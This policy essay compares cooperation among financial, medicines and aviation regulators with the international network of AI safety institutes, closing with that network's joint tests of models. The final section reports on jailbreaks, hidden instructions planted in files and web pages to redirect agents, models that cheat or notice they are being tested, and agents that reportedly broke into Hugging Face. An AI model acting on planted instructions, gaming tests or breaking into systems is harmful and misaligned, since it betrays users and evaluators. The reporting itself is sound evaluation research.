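The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision mainly writes standards, which central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions agree on by consensus. The standards have no legal force in a jurisdiction until that jurisdiction adopts them in its own rules, and the Committee cannot fine a member for failing to adopt them.

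The Basel Committee can publish assessments of its members' rules. Since 2012, supervisors from other member countries have compared each member's rules with the agreed standard and graded them on a four-point scale, from compliant to non-compliant. The Committee has now reviewed every member's rules on risk-based capital, short-term and long-term funding, and large exposures to a single borrower.

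The assessments have had mixed results. China and Switzerland amended some of their rules in 2013, while the assessors were still at work. In December 2014 the assessors graded the European Union's capital rules "materially non-compliant", partly because the rules were lenient on loans to small businesses and exempted some derivatives from a capital charge. The EU still kept both policies in the banking law it passed ten years later. A bad grade seems to get a member to change a rule when it has no strong reason to keep it, but European politicians cared more about cheaper loans for small firms than about a better grade.

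The last part of Basel III, the package of reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis, has been a harder test. It limits how far banks can use their own estimates of risk to reduce the capital they must hold. The Committee finished most of it in 2017 and planned for it to take effect in 2022, then postponed it to January 2023 because of the pandemic.

By the end of September 2025, the revised rules on credit risk and operational risk were in force in around 80 per cent of member jurisdictions, but the market-risk rules were in force in only about 40 per cent. Only a third of members had implemented all the standards, and seven still lacked even draft rules for at least one, according to *Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall*. In March 2026, the Committee's governing body announced that about 75 per cent of jurisdictions had implemented the standards or soon would (MLex's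 *Central bank governors, supervisors cite progress on full Basel III implementation* (2026)). That figure includes countries that had not finished, so it can be consistent with the earlier finding of one third.

The United States is the most important of the members that are late in adopting Basel III. American regulators proposed rules in 2023, met fierce opposition from banks, and started again. The new version had no implementation date, which made it hard for banks' risk teams to get money to prepare (Bautzer and Wilkes (2026), *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*). It was still a proposal in June, when banking and housing groups were asking for a start no earlier than 2028 (Wolak (2026), *Banking, housing finance groups urge Basel III capital rule changes*).

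Britain also postponed its version to January 2027, and the EU postponed its market-risk rules to the same date. Both did so partly because they did not know what the United States would do, and neither wanted its banks to hold more capital than their American competitors. The Committee's next round of assessments will run until 2030, but its grades cannot force the United States to adopt a rule.

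Even so, most members adopted most of the package without any legal obligation, and many overrode their own banks' objections to do so. The Basel Committee has been slow and its members have not fully complied, but it has still influenced national rules.

### The Federal Reserve leaves the climate network

The late American rules might suggest that a more independent regulator would keep its promises better. The Federal Reserve is a good test because it is among the most formally independent public bodies. Its governors have 14-year terms, and it doesn't rely on Congress for annual funding.

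In December 2020, a few weeks after Joe Biden won the presidential election, the Fed joined the Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and supervisors that studies the financial risks of climate change. The Fed left on 17 January 2025, three days before Donald Trump returned to office. It said the network's work had spread to subjects outside the Fed's statutory mandate.

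This explanation is partly convincing. The network had grown quickly and taken on new topics, and the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, had insisted two years earlier that the Fed would not become a "climate policymaker". But legal interpretation alone does not easily explain the timing of both decisions. Republicans had long criticised the Fed's membership, and the Fed lost little by leaving. Trump was not yet president and could not have ordered the withdrawal, so its governors' legal protection against instructions was irrelevant. That protection cannot stop them from anticipating what the next government will want.

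One exit is weak evidence, and American authorities have stayed in other networks. The Fed still belongs to the Basel Committee. In May 2026 IOSCO's members elected SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda as a vice-chair of its board, according to Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Concludes 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026).

The difference most likely comes from what each authority gains from membership. The SEC needs foreign bank records to win its cases, whichever party is in power. The climate network gave the Fed research and shared methods, much of which it could read without joining. An independent authority is probably most reliable as a partner when the agreement helps it do work its own law requires, and independence alone adds less to its reliability than one might hope.

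### Verdier's critique and the replies

In *A New World Order*, Slaughter (2004) imagined a world covered by an "increasingly dense lattice" of links between national institutions. Pierre-Hugues Verdier objects that regulators answer to domestic interests and have no concessions to offer outside their own field. Writing for Opinio Juris, he describes how their agreements break down.

When a proposed standard would help some countries and hurt others, the network has to weaken it or let the most powerful countries impose the version they prefer. After everyone has agreed to a standard, each regulator comes under pressure to enforce it less strictly on its own country's firms. The network can't stop this, so the standard breaks down over time.

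Verdier tested this on networks in banking, securities and competition law. He argues that banks drove Basel II, the version agreed in 2004, which let large banks use their internal risk models to help set their own capital requirements. The financial crisis showed that this was a bad idea. In securities, cooperation worked among the big financial centres but was harder with offshore ones, which attract business by offering secrecy. Powerful countries had to pressure them through other bodies, such as the OECD.

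A reply published by Opinio Juris makes the fair point that networks should be compared with treaties, which also fail. The grand bargains Verdier's argument seems to favour have often produced institutions that signed up everybody and then did very little. The reply also defends coordination as an achievement in itself, comparing it to an ordinary contract, which is no less worthwhile because both sides expect to gain. But it concedes that networks "do not work when we would most like them to work". During the 2008 crisis, the Basel Committee had almost nothing to offer, and political leaders in the G20 took over.

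Both pieces date from April 2009, and later events partly contradict Verdier. Several offshore centres have signed the IOSCO memorandum, including Mauritius in 2012 and Belize in 2026, and Guernsey has signed the enhanced one. Verdier might attribute these signatures to pressure, since IOSCO had threatened to name the countries that stayed out and to reduce their influence, but that pressure came from the network itself, which is more than he thought networks could do.

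He has been closer to right about banking. The Basel Committee did acquire a way to monitor its members, and has used it on all of them. Monitoring has made it easy to see who is breaking the agreement, but the EU's exemptions and the missing American rules suggest that members can often tolerate being seen to break it.

### What AI testers could borrow

Much of the IOSCO memorandum would suit AI testing with little change. An institute that shares a test result could limit its use to named purposes, require consent before the recipient passes it to a trade ministry or an enforcement agency, and require notice if a court or legislature demands it. The memorandum's rule that information stays protected after a member leaves would be particularly valuable, given how quickly governments have changed the mandates of their AI bodies. An institute would not need statutory power over developers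 to agree to any of these terms.

The admission test is harder to copy. Applicants must begin IOSCO's questionnaire by citing the laws that let them obtain the information. The UK AI Security Institute would have no law to cite, and no other British body has a general power to demand access to a model. The EU AI Office could give a good answer for models already on sale. South Korea's institute might be able to rely on the science ministry's inspection powers, as IOSCO lets a securities regulator rely on another government body. An AI version of the test would leave most institutes on the equivalent of Appendix B, but their legislatures would at least have a precise list of what was missing.

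Without such powers, an institute can share only what a developer has agreed to let it share. An agreement between institutes therefore gives each side less access to information than one between financial regulators. When the SEC asked the FSA for help, the FSA could obtain papers it had never seen, even if their owners wanted to keep them private. An AI institute that receives a similar request can only search its own files and ask the company to provide more voluntarily.

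AI safety institutes also deal with a different kind of information from financial regulators. Securities law requires firms to keep records of their trades, so a foreign regulator usually asks for something that already exists and means much the same to everyone. Nobody knows whether a new AI model can help to build a weapon until somebody tests it, and the result depends on how they run the test. A foreign institute would need the method and perhaps access to the model before it could rely on the result, so sharing results properly would require more disclosure than sharing bank statements does.

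Reciprocity would also be weaker among AI safety bodies. Almost every country has a stock market and fraudsters who use foreign bank accounts, so a financial regulator that helps today can expect to need help later. But the most capable AI models come mainly from companies in two countries. An American body would receive many requests about American models and have few to make in return, so it would have less reason to help unless its partners could offer something else, such as better tests or knowledge of attacks on their own systems.

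The clause on "essential national interest" might cause the most trouble for AI safety institutes. Securities regulators can accept it because most governments are happy to see insider traders caught and rarely have a national interest in protecting them. Leading AI developers, however, are often national assets, and the findings that foreign institutes would most want, on weapons and cyber-attacks, are the ones a government could most easily justify withholding.

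## Medicines and aviation: relying on another country's inspectors

Securities regulators ask each other for records and draw their own conclusions from them. Medicines and aviation regulators often go further and skip a check because a foreign authority has already done it. This is called mutual recognition, and an AI institute would do much the same if it accepted another institute's test of a model. It saves a great deal of work, but one authority's mistake can affect every country that relied on it.

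### An agreement that sat unused

In 1998 the European Union and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement with an annex on inspections of medicine factories. Inspectors check that a factory follows good manufacturing practice, which covers areas such as raw materials, operating procedures and the investigation of faulty batches. Each side promised to rely on the other's inspections once it had judged the other's system equivalent to its own, and they allowed three years for these assessments.

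The US and European sides had agreed on criteria but not on how to apply them. GAO's *Mutual Recognition Agreement* (1999), a report from Congress's audit office, found that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not worked out how to use the criteria to judge European authorities. The FDA expected to need about $10 million for the transition and the first year of operation, including the cost of about 125 full-time staff. The two sides never fully implemented the annex.

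The law was also an obstacle, because inspection reports can contain trade secrets. Until Congress changed the law in 2012, the FDA could not share certain kinds with foreign governments without the company's written consent. According to the FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Frequently Asked Questions and Answers* (2023), the agency must first certify that the foreign government has the "authority and demonstrated ability" to protect the information, and then obtain a written promise that it will. This is an information gateway, like the one that lets Britain's financial regulator send papers abroad. The 2012 law also authorised the FDA to recognise inspections by capable foreign regulators.

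In September 2014 the EU invited the FDA to observe its audits of member states' authorities. After more than two years of these observations, the two sides replaced the old annex. The American trade representative signed the new one on 19 January 2017, the day before Donald Trump first took office, and the EU signed in March. Trump's officials could easily have let it lapse, but the FDA carried it out on schedule, probably because it reduced the agency's workload and was too technical to attract a political fight.

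### Five years of assessing the assessors

The new annex, which the Official Journal of the European Union's *Decision No 1/2017* (2017) prints in full, spells out what the old one had left open. The FDA assessed each EU country's authority separately, because countries apply EU rules in their own ways:

1. Auditors from the EU's joint programme examined the authority against 78 indicators and watched its inspectors at work in a factory. The FDA had three months' notice and could send observers.
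2. The authority sent the FDA the audit report, four inspection reports, the training files of the inspectors who had carried them out, its procedures, a list of its factories and a questionnaire on conflicts of interest.
3. The FDA had the package translated. It then had 70 days to judge the authority on seven criteria: legal power to inspect, handling of conflicts of interest, ability to assess risk, oversight of factories, resources, trained inspectors, and the tools to protect the public from bad medicines.
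4. The FDA recognised the authority or explained what it had to fix before a reassessment.
5. A recognised authority faces a new audit every five to six years, and the FDA can suspend recognition if it gives reasons.

The EU had only one American authority to assess and finished in the summer of 2017. The FDA had 28 European authorities to assess and two teams to do it. It recognised the first eight on 1 November 2017 and the last, Slovakia's, on 11 July 2019. The annex would have ended automatically four days later if the FDA had received all the paperwork on time but had not finished its assessments.

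That deadline must have helped, given what happened to the 1998 version. Drug companies also had a reason to want every country recognised. European importers had to keep retesting batches of American medicines until the FDA had approved all the national authorities for human medicines, so one slow assessment delayed the benefit for everyone.

The FDA could recognize an authority's inspections for some drugs and not others. According to its web page *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*, Slovakia's recognition for human medicines covers only factories making certain active ingredients for drugs taken by mouth. Malta's excludes sterile drugs and some other drugs. Partial recognition makes sense for an authority that is good at some inspections but has little experience of others.

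Even under full recognition, the FDA and its foreign counterpart each accept the factual findings in the other's report but decide for themselves what to do about them. If a French inspector finds mould in a factory, the FDA can rely on that finding and still choose a different penalty from the one French regulators choose. The FDA can reject a report that is inconsistent or inadequate, as long as it explains why. It can also inspect the factory itself after giving notice, though both sides expect this to be rare.

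Sharing reports also lets each side check the other's inspections. An experienced inspector who reads the whole report can often tell whether a colleague was thorough. Other mutual recognition agreements for medicines rely mainly on exchanging certificates, according to the National Academies' *Regulating Medicines in a Globalized World* (2020), and a certificate shows only that a factory passed.

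### How many inspections the agreement saved

FDA associate commissioner Abdoo (2019) reported in *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* that by December 2019 the agency had put off 157 inspections in the EU after reading European reports. European authorities had carried out 29 inspections at the FDA's request, and the FDA had done 14 for them. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the FDA also said it had cut its routine surveillance inspections in the EU by 25 per cent in 2019 alone.

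Later inspection counts are consistent with a real saving, though the pandemic and a shortage of inspectors make them hard to interpret. The figures below come from GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) and leave out inspections that European authorities did in the FDA's place.

| FDA drug inspections in | Fiscal year 2019 | Fiscal year 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 69 | 20 | −71% |
| Switzerland | 29 | 37 | +28% |
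| India | 305 | 212 | −30% |
| China | 167 | 90 | −46% |
| All countries, including the US | 1,671 | 1,065 | −36% |

The FDA recognised Germany's authorities in June 2019, but its agreement with Switzerland did not come into force until 2023. The two neighbours are a useful comparison because the FDA's inspections fell by far more than average in Germany and rose in Switzerland. The numbers are small, however, and the FDA might have had other reasons to visit Swiss factories.

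The FDA still duplicates some European work. GMP News' *More FDA Inspections again*, a trade report, noted that FDA inspections in the EU rose further in 2023 and that the agreement would have covered about three-quarters of them. The FDA publishes two counts of the partner inspections it uses, and they disagree, so neither alone is a safe guide to whether reliance is growing. Its yearly reports on drug quality counted 109 European inspections for fiscal year 2019 (FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* (2020)) and only 61 by all its partners for 2025 (FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality*). In its reports to Congress, which also cover animal drugs, the FDA recognised 206 routine partner inspections in 2024 (FDA's *Inspections of Establishments*) and 392 in 2025 (FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments*).

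These figures measure effort saved, not whether medicines became safer. Abdoo acknowledged that a National Academies committee had found surprisingly little data on how well such agreements work. Regulators can also rely on foreign inspectors because they have too few of their own. The FDA's vacancies for drug investigators rose from 25 to 51 between November 2021 and June 2024, and GAO reported that the agency was still using trusted foreign regulators' reports in place of inspections. A short-staffed authority may accept a weak report because it has nobody to send.

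### A council of regulators and drug companies

Regulators can rely on each other more easily if they ask companies for the same evidence. In medicines, many of these shared requirements come from ICH, which regulators and industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States founded in 1990 as the International Conference on Harmonisation. Working groups of experts from regulators and industry draft guidelines on subjects such as testing how long a drug keeps or running a clinical trial. One of ICH's main achievements is a common format for applications to sell a new medicine, agreed in 2000.

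For its first 25 years ICH was not a legal entity, and its founders controlled it. In October 2015 it became an association under Swiss law, with an assembly of members, written rules for joining and a new name, the International Council for Harmonisation. The regulators of Brazil and South Korea joined in 2016, and those of China and Singapore in 2017. By 2025 ICH had more than 20 members.

The new legal form helped, because an association can collect fees, employ staff and give a newcomer defined rights. The entry requirements probably mattered more. A regulator applying to join must have attended several meetings, sent experts to working groups and implemented three basic guidelines, on stability testing, the manufacture of active ingredients and clinical trials. It then has to adopt five more within a set period. Like IOSCO's admission test, the entry requirements give a country a reason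 to change its rules before it joins. The founders could have written similar requirements without forming a Swiss association, but they introduced both at once, so their effects are hard to separate.

ICH's guidelines remained non-binding after it incorporated. Each regulator still has to adopt them domestically, as the founding regulators had been doing since the 1990s without a legal entity. ICH can press a member that falls behind, but it cannot change that member's law.

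Drug companies still help to write the guidelines, although only the regulators approve the final versions. Company scientists know things that regulators do not, and they can help ensure that the guidelines are practical to follow. Critics have long worried that large companies use the process to set requirements that suit them. The EU's code of practice for AI carries the same risk, but a medicines regulator can refuse to approve a drug even if the company followed every guideline.

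### Accepting another country's aircraft

Aviation authorities rely on each other even more, since an airliner may land in three countries in a day. Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, requires countries to recognise the airworthiness certificates that other countries issue to aircraft on their registers, provided the issuing country's requirements meet international minimum standards. A French airliner can therefore fly to the United States without a new inspection.

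The treaty does not oblige France to accept an American design for its own airlines, so governments cover this with bilateral agreements. The US and the EU signed theirs in 2008, and it took effect in 2011. The authority in the manufacturer's home country examines the design in detail and certifies it. The importing authority then validates that certificate, focusing on new features and points where its own rules differ. For simple changes, it may accept the home authority's approval without technical review.

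The arrangement suits both sides because certifying an airliner takes years and a large staff. But the importing authority gets only a partial view of the aircraft and has to trust the home authority to point out anything unusual.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) validated the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, relying largely on work by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The aircraft had new software called MCAS, which could push its nose down without any action by the pilot, based on a reading from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

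By custom, other authorities would have waited for the FAA to decide whether the aircraft was safe to fly. On 11 March the FAA told them it was. China and Indonesia grounded the MAX the same day. Singapore, Australia, Britain and EASA followed on 12 March, while the FAA insisted it had found no basis for grounding the aircraft. Canada acted on 13 March, citing satellite data that suggested the two flights had behaved alike, and the FAA grounded the MAX a few hours later on similar evidence.

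| Authority | Grounded the MAX in 2019 | Cleared it to return |
|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March | December 2021, with airline flights from January 2023 |
| EU (EASA) | 12 March | 27 January 2021 |
| Canada | 13 March | January 2021 |
| United States (FAA) | 13 March | 18 November 2020 |

No agreement prevented these decisions, because every country controls its own airspace. China's trade dispute with the United States may have influenced its decision, but Britain, Australia and the EU did the same thing a day later because they had stopped believing that the FAA would act in time.

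The FAA then asked foreign authorities to help find out what had gone wrong with the certification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review brought together experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, including those of China and the EU. Christopher Hart, a former head of America's accident investigation board, led the review, which published its report in October 2019.

The review looked closely at delegation. American law allows the FAA to let a manufacturer's employees check on its behalf that a design meets the rules. About 1,500 people at Boeing worked in this system, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw them. The review found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS and had been too little involved to assess independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. Boeing had described the software in fragments across different documents, which made it hard for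 officials to see what the whole system did. The review also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on some of the employees acting for the FAA.

The reviewers did not call for an end to delegation, which Europe also uses in a different form. The FAA would need an enormous staff to check every part itself, and Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best. But the FAA had delegated so much that it could no longer tell when it needed to check the work itself. A foreign authority that trusted the FAA's certificate was therefore partly trusting Boeing, probably without realising how much.

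### Doing more checks without ending the agreement

EASA told the FAA in spring 2019 that it would approve Boeing's changes itself and review the design more widely, including parts of the flight controls unrelated to MCAS. Its pilots made their own test flights in September 2020. EASA cleared the aircraft ten weeks after the FAA and attached some different conditions, such as allowing pilots to silence a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker. Canada set a similar condition after its own review.

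Some of these checks later influenced American law. European and Canadian regulators had wanted another safeguard against bad sensor readings and a proper way to switch off false warnings. In December 2022 Congress required Boeing to fit both to the MAX fleet over the following years. Two years earlier it had tightened the FAA's control over delegation, so foreign regulators' doubts seem to have helped people in Washington who wanted a stricter regulator.

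The US–EU agreement stayed in force throughout. Its terms had always let EASA look more closely, and EASA began to do so more often. This was expensive for Boeing. In January 2021 the company delayed its next large airliner, the 777X, to late 2023 and recorded a $6.5 billion charge against the programme. It attributed this partly to a new assessment of what certification authorities around the world would require. Boeing also decided to change some of the aircraft's flight-control hardware.

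EASA still trusted some of the FAA's decisions. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, the FAA grounded similar aircraft and EASA adopted the FAA's order. An authority can doubt its partner's judgement of a new design and still accept an urgent safety order, particularly when following the order is the cautious choice.

In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing final airworthiness certificates for some new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with FAA inspectors doing the job in alternate weeks. These certificates cover individual aircraft coming off the production line, so this is a smaller step than delegating the approval of a design. Alternating weeks also lets the FAA compare Boeing's checks with its own.

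Politics is a newer source of strain. In January 2026 Trump threatened to withdraw American certification from Canadian-built aircraft until Canada approved several business jets made by the American company Gulfstream. EASA also has to validate American designs, so it could face the same demand. If a president can use certification as leverage, foreign authorities have to ask whether the FAA's next decision rests on engineering or trade policy. They would have similar doubts about a test result from the US AI centre because it now works so closely with the White House.

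### Europe's trust in a shrinking FDA

The FDA has been through even more upheaval. In March 2025 the US health department announced that the agency would lose about 3,500 jobs, though it promised to spare inspectors and drug reviewers. In late 2025 two successive heads of the FDA's drug centre left within about a month of each other. Sufficient resources are one of the annex's seven criteria, so European authorities had grounds to ask for a new assessment of the FDA.

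EU authorities instead decided to rely more on the FDA. From 1 October 2025, they could use FDA inspections of factories outside the United States, for example in India, and postpone their own case by case. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026), the FDA finished assessing the EU's authorities for veterinary medicines on 29 May 2026, and European importers could stop retesting American animal medicines from that day.

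Europe may have been carrying out an existing plan, since its decision on outside factories followed a pilot programme. But the FDA's inspectors also kept working, and carried out 1,248 drug quality inspections in fiscal year 2025, compared with 972 the year before. Almost all the increase was inside the United States, and some of it may come from medical-gas plants, which the FDA included in its report for the first time. Foreign inspections barely changed, rising from 540 to 546. A European regulator deciding whether to visit a factory in India probably cared more about that steadiness than about who was running the drug centre.

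The agreement still excludes human vaccines. The joint committee that runs it was supposed to consider including them by July 2022, and the FDA later postponed the question until July 2025. In June 2026 the European agency still described their inclusion as a matter for a later stage. The exclusion is much older than the current dispute over American vaccine policy, so it is not evidence of a new loss of trust.

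If European authorities began to doubt the FDA, they might not announce it. They could immediately stop using its reports on Indian factories, because that part of the agreement is optional, and they could inspect more American factories themselves by calling each visit an exception. The agreement would still be in force, and the change would show up only in inspection statistics that are already hard to interpret.

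### What AI institutes could copy and what they lack

AI institutes could borrow several parts of the medicines agreement. Before relying on a partner, an institute could watch it run a test, read a few of its past reports in full and ask how it handles conflicts of interest. It could recognise the partner's work on some subjects only, such as cyber-attacks but not biological weapons, much as the FDA limited its recognition of Malta's and Slovakia's factory inspections. It could also accept the partner's findings but decide for itself what they mean.

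The greatest difficulty is that AI testing has no mature standard. Factory inspectors on both sides of the Atlantic follow essentially harmonised rules, and auditors judge the inspectors against 78 indicators. AI institutes have nothing comparable, and changing a few test settings can completely change a result, as happened in Japan's test of GLM-5.3. Until institutes agree on how to run a test, recognising a partner would mean accepting its methods as well as its competence.

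AI products also change much faster than factories or airliners. A factory that passes inspection this year will probably use much the same equipment next year, and airlines fly the same design for decades, but a developer may replace an AI model within months. Institutes therefore have little time to repeat each other's tests, which makes relying on a partner more attractive but also gives them less chance to learn from mistakes. An assessment of a partner's staff and procedures would stay useful for longer than an assessment of its result on any one model, although the FDA's approach took almost five years from the first audits to the last recognition.

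Medicines and aviation regulators also have legal powers on both sides. The first of the seven criteria is the legal power to inspect, and the last is the tools to protect the public. The British institute and the American centre would fail both, so neither could promise a second test to a partner that doubted the first. The FDA can ask a European authority to reinspect a factory, and can inspect it itself if the authority declines.

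The FAA had all the legal power it needed and still missed the danger in MCAS, because it depended on what Boeing's employees told it. AI institutes depend on developers in a similar way, so a partner receiving a test report would need to know which results the institute produced itself and which it took from the developer. Institutes could state this in their reports without waiting for any agreement.

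## The international network of AI safety institutes

AI safety institutes have had an international network since November 2024. Their technical staff work with each other directly, as staff at financial and medicines regulators do, but few members are regulators. In two years, the members have run three joint tests and agreed on how to carry out one type of evaluation. They have also removed "safety" from the network's name.

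### Ten members and very few rules

Ten countries and the EU agreed on the idea of an international network in May 2024 in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which the UK government published. They hoped their institutes would exchange tests and data, share information about models' risks "as appropriate", and monitor safety incidents, but the statement lists these only as steps that cooperation "may include" and does not commit the parties to any of them.

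The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), the US government announced in September that Kenya would be the final member for the time being. Germany and Italy signed in Seoul but did not become members. India signed only the broader *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). China had attended the Bletchley summit but was "notable by its absence", according to Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November*.

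The Network's membership had not changed by July 2026. India was still not a member, although it has had its own institute since early 2025 and the Network arranged to meet at India's AI summit in February 2026.

The members launched the Network in San Francisco with a mission statement that described it as "a forum", according to TIME. The Network has no treaty and no admission test like IOSCO's. Neither the Seoul statement nor the later announcements provide for a secretariat or a budget. The more than $11 million that governments and other funders announced at the launch was for research on AI-generated content, as Jackson (2024) reported in *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*.

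The network's members do its work themselves. Singapore, for example, co-leads the group on testing, according to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*. This arrangement is cheap and lets an institute take part without a new law, but a member can also stop contributing without formally leaving.

### Three joint tests

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
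|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Two unnamed models for fraud and data leaks, two for hacking |
| Subject | Maths, reading and general knowledge | Safeguards and hacking ability | AI agents |
| Languages | 14, on one of three benchmarks | 10 | 9, for fraud and data leaks |
| Who ran the main tests | US, UK and Singapore | Singapore for safeguards, UK for hacking | Singapore for fraud and data leaks; UK, EU and Australia for hacking |

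The test in November 2024 showed how much institutes' results can differ even when they use the same method. On a set of school maths problems, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all showed Llama eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore scored the model at 89.9 per cent, the UK at 94.8 and the US at 96.4. The teams then compared their code and the model's answers, and found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final answer differently. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2, which left 1.6 points between the highest and lowest scores, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

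For a reading test, the US, UK and Singapore institutes deliberately wrote different prompts. The US institute spent extra time improving its own and got a score of 82.7, compared with 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for the UK. In a test for a dangerous ability, a nine-point gap could decide whether a model looks safe.

The institutes could settle the maths disagreement because Llama was an open model and the questions were public, so nobody needed permission to exchange transcripts. This would be much harder with an unreleased model whose developer had not agreed to let other countries see its answers.

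For the February 2025 test, members translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy and other harms. Singapore ran the prompts, another AI model graded the answers, and people at each institute checked the grades in their own languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, though within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English results. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round them. In some languages, the models gave a warning but then gave partial instructions for doing harm.

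The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that people who checked the automated grades found errors, particularly in Telugu and Farsi, although the grades had looked fairly consistent across languages. This is a good argument for an international network, because few countries employ testers who can read all ten languages.

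The July 2025 test was harder because it involved agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each language. In some, the user asked the agent to do something harmful. In others, the user was innocent, but an attacker had hidden instructions in a file or web page that the agent would read. A few were ordinary requests that an agent could easily handle carelessly, such as posting a batch of tweets when one contained a password.

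The larger model passed an average of 46 per cent of the tasks across languages and the smaller one 23 per cent. An agent could also fail by refusing an innocent request, so not every failure was harmful. AI graders disagreed with human ones in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the grader and the language, and were usually more lenient. Canada's testers noticed that the models resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, apparently because they were worse at using tools in Farsi. The testers expected this resistance to disappear as the models improved.

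In the hacking strand, the UK, the EU AI Office and Australia gave two open models the same 119 tasks under different settings. The choice of benchmark affected the scores far more than any setting did. The better model solved about two-thirds of the tasks in one benchmark and a tenth in the other, and doubling the amount of text it could process hardly helped. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) presents this work as a contribution of expertise from the EU's regulator. This suggests that an enforcer can work with bodies that have no legal powers as long as the models are public.

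The members were open about problems with their tests. One hacking task named the wrong file, which ruined four of one model's ten attempts. But they missed other problems. In their results, one model gets worse as its answers become more random, but in their recommendations they attribute this to the other model. Canada and France also give different English pass rates for the same model in the fraud and data-leak tests (57.1 and 60 per cent), perhaps because they treated unusable answers differently. A permanent staff might have caught these inconsistencies.

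All these models are now well out of date, so the lessons about method matter more than the scores. The members said from the start that method was their main interest. Even so, they were very discreet about the results. In February 2025 they named the two models in the language test but did not say which model got which score, and in July they did not name the models at all. They chose to be this discreet, since they could have tested the open models without anyone's permission. Japan's institute has since published scores for named models on its own, which suggests that ten governments acting together find it harder to publish results that might embarrass a company than one government acting alone.

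Smaller groups may also be better at studying why results differ. For *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the Singaporean and South Korean institutes agreed on how to score agents doing 12 routine office and web tasks. Each then built its own test environment to test whether the environment affected the findings.

### A new name and a guide to automated testing

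In December 2025 the network's members met in San Diego, and it was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to the Network's "evolving priorities" and the pace of AI development.

Two months later the members published eight areas of consensus, listed in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Most are sound scientific practice. Testers should decide what they want to learn before they begin, explain their methods so that others can repeat the work, check transcripts for errors and state how uncertain the results are. They should also report each evaluation separately, write headline findings that non-specialists can understand, and consider other languages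 and cultures.

The members left five questions open:

- whether a test should start from a theory of how the model could cause harm
- what to test first when money and time are short
- what to share and what to keep private
- how flexible a standard report template should be
- how to test a whole AI system, including its tools, as well as the model inside it

Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first detailed guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It is for independent testers, including private firms, and much of its advice is practical. It recommends that testers try out ideas on a handful of questions, use 70 to 80 per cent of the questions to improve their prompts, and keep the rest for the final score. Otherwise the prompts may suit those particular questions, and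 testers may overestimate what the model can do. The guide also recommends recording whether safeguards were on, keeping full logs, and looking for signs that the model cheated or realised it was in a test.

The guide covers only tests that software can grade. It leaves out agents, attempts to break safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person do harm, tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, and how to interpret the results. Starting with the easiest kind of test made sense, but the members finished the guide in the same month that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

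### Why the members dropped "safety"

One explanation for the new name is that it kept the United States in the Network. The Americans had led the November 2024 test with the UK and Singapore, and helped to analyse the one in February 2025. They did not take part in the July 2025 test, although the participants used American code for one of the hacking benchmarks. By then the Trump administration had removed "safety" from the name of its own centre. In December the US hosted the meeting that confirmed the Network's new name.

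American officials can now defend their membership at home. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the aim of taking part as advancing practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The July guide also builds on a NIST draft, so the Americans have influenced what the other members recommend, which is the kind of regulatory export Slaughter described.

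A less charitable view is that the Network survived by giving up its purpose. In Seoul, governments wanted institutes to share information about dangerous models and monitor incidents. Neither the February list nor the July guide deals with incidents, and the members now describe their goal as trust and "adoption". Before the launch, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) had urged members to seek agreement on safety frameworks, the policies companies use to manage severe risks, but the guide does not attempt this.

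The network's survival is probably the better explanation for the change, though no member has said so publicly. It was a reasonable goal, since most leading developers are American and a network without the US government would have much less to discuss. But to achieve it, the members accepted a remit so narrow that they could follow every recommendation without warning each other about a dangerous model.

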